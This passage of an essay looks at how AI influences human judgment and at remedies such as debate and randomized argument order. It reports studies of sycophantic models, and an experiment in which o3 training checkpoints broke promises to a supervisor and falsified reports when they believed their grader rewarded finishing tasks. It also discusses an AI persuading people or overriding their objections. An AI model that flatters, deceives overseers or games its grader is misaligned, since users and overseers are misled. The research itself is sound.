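An AI can also win approval by agreeing with people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. In experiments with 1,604 people, talking with a flattering model about a personal conflict left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated the flattering answers as better and trusted that model more.

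Flattery poses a different problem from persuasion for an AI that defers to human judgment, because it pushes people further toward what they already think. One-boxers and two-boxers who discuss Newcomb's problem with a flattering model may all become more confident in their original choice. Reflection with such an assistant would entrench mistakes instead of correcting them, and participants would probably rate it highly.

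The study closest to a philosophical test is *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023). ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one life to save five and sometimes against it. The researchers showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans, who then judged a trolley case. People's verdicts moved toward the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. About 80% said the advice hadn't affected their answer, so an AI can't find out whether it has steered someone just by asking them.

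### Training that makes a model side with its grader

These studies show that AI can influence human judgment, but not whether training gives a model any tendency to pursue approval at the expense of what its developers want. That is hard to test, because a model that pursues its grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards that.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with these preferences swapped.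 Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty thus depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. The result held in a second test, where the model could falsify a report. The researchers also tested the model on harmless coding-style questions, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, it increasingly sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Its choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more obedient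 to everyone.

These tests involved coding and honesty, not persuasion, and the versions tested lacked the safety training that products normally go through. Still, a person who approves or rejects an AI's answers is also a grader. A model that pursues her approval might tell her what she already believes. If it can also predict how she will react to different explanations, it might choose the one that makes her approve. Højmark and colleagues didn't test for that, and it would be a natural next experiment.

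### Asking what people would have judged anyway

One remedy is for the AI to defer to what people would have concluded without its influence. Christiano's proposal already does roughly this, since his AI tries to predict the result of idealized reflection. If Dana's actual verdict is only evidence about that result, steering her makes that evidence less reliable.

Suppose the AI thinks Dana is equally likely to end up favoring one box or two after reflection, and that her unsteered verdict today would match that conclusion 70% of the time. If she says "one box", the AI becomes 70% confident that this is what she would conclude. Now suppose it first nudges her toward one box in a way that works 60% of the time, whatever she would conclude on reflection. The probability that she says "one box" is then:

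If reflection would favor one box: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88

If reflection would favor two boxes: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72

Her answer now makes the AI only 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.72), or 55%, confident. An AI trying to learn what Dana would conclude therefore has a good reason not to steer her, but an AI seeking her approval today doesn't have that reason. Designers would need to build the first kind, but training an AI on people's actual verdicts could produce the second.

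The simplest way to get uninfluenced judgments is to use old ones. No chatbot influenced the philosophers who answered the 2009 survey, and relying on their answers requires no theory of good persuasion. But their answers don't reflect any good arguments that an AI might have given them. As AIs become part of how people learn and argue, it will also get harder to estimate what anyone would have thought without them. An AI might discount every unexpected change of mind as a sign of manipulation, but philosophers also change their minds unexpectedly when they find a better argument.

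Designers would presumably want to keep the helpful influence and remove the rest, which requires an account of which influences are helpful. So only the crudest form of this remedy avoids the need for a theory of good persuasion.

### Having AIs argue opposite sides

Two AIs could argue for opposite answers, so that each has a reason to expose the other's tricks. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where judges answered questions about a story that only the debating models could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

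Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI models as judges and tested them on a wider range of questions. The judges did better with debate than when answering directly if the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but otherwise the results were mixed. Newcomb's problem seems closer to the mixed cases, because the judge already has all the relevant information.

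Researchers can run a debate without a theory of good persuasion, but to trust its outcome they need some reason to think that the correct side is easier to defend. They could check the verdicts on the story questions against the text. They have no such check for decision theory, so a win might only show which model argued better.

Debate could still protect Dana's verdict from the AI's preferences without making it more accurate. If the two AIs are equally skilled, their influence may roughly cancel out and leave her with the view she was inclined toward, although one of them has to speak first and the order could affect her judgment.

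In a reply to Carlsmith, Dai is skeptical of the whole family of methods for supervising AIs that are more capable than their supervisors. He finds the public results underwhelming so far and expects special difficulties in philosophy. He also doubts that human evaluations are safe once a superhuman system is optimizing for them.

### Recovering afterwards

Dai considers two technical approaches promising. One is to solve metaphilosophy well enough that an AI can distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. That would supply the missing theory, but people would have to find it first. The other is to accept that some corruption will happen and try to undo it later.

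He calls this a hybrid approach. The AI's ultimate goal is defined by what idealized humans would conclude. These might be accurate simulations of people living together in safe, familiar surroundings where nobody can manipulate them. At first the AI can't work out what they would conclude, so it learns from real people instead. If those people become corrupted, the AI may later be capable enough to work out the idealized conclusions directly. It could then undo the damage, for example by persuading people out of their corrupted views.

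This would do nothing about harm the AI had already caused, such as a binding commitment it made while relying on corrupted judgments. Dai also expects that any corruption before an AI adopts the hybrid design would probably be permanent, so he wants people to start work on the design early.

A more troubling problem is that people who have changed their minds will see an attempt to change them back as manipulation. A corrigible AI would have to stop if they told it to, and their judgment would stay corrupted. An AI that carried on could restore their judgment if it had understood the idealized humans correctly, but if it was wrong, it would be overriding sound judgment and nobody could correct it. Outsiders would have great difficulty telling which was happening.

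The hybrid approach also still needs some account of good persuasion, because somebody has to decide who the idealized humans are, what they can read and who may argue with them. That is probably easier than writing a theory of good persuasion, because people can often recognize a bad environment for thinking without being able to define a good one. Dai says the approach may still involve hard philosophical problems.

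Shah, who would have a corrigible AI help with such problems, suggests that AI might even narrow the gap between technological and philosophical progress. He reasons that humans are only barely capable of philosophy, so there may be more room for improvement there. He calls these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong.

### Limiting what the AI may say

In one of the experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed. It sent about 55 words per message after a 92-second delay, where it had previously sent 294 words almost at once. The number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI lost its lead over elite debaters, who had by then received extra coaching.

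Enforcing this limit requires only a word count and a clock, not a theory of persuasion. But the coached debaters moved listeners by almost 10 points, so the slowed AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. A word limit also wouldn't have protected Dana, whose verdict depended on the order of two short arguments.

It would be better if the AI did not choose the order in which overseers hear the arguments. Suppose 100 overseers consider Newcomb's problem, and 35 would take one box and 25 would take both regardless of which argument they heard first, while the other 40 would side with the first argument they heard.

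| Order of the arguments | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for one box first, for everyone | 75 | 25 |
| Argument for two boxes first, for everyone | 35 | 65 |
| Random order for each person | About 55 | About 45 |

An AI that chose the order of the arguments could report a clear majority for either answer. If it randomized the order, it would find a narrow majority for one box, but it would also find that about 75% of those who heard the argument for one box first chose one box, compared with about 35% of the others. It should then treat the question as undecided, because many of its overseers have no settled view for it to follow.

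This test works because nearly everyone agrees that the order of the arguments shouldn't matter. People can randomize the wording and the answer format for the same reason. How to handle the content of an explanation is much less clear. A causal decision theorist might say that the smoking case is the best introduction to Newcomb's problem, because it shows why an act can be bad news without doing any harm. An evidential decision theorist might call the same introduction loaded. Deciding whether the AI may use it requires a view on which considerations are relevant, and that is a large part of what the two theories disagree about.
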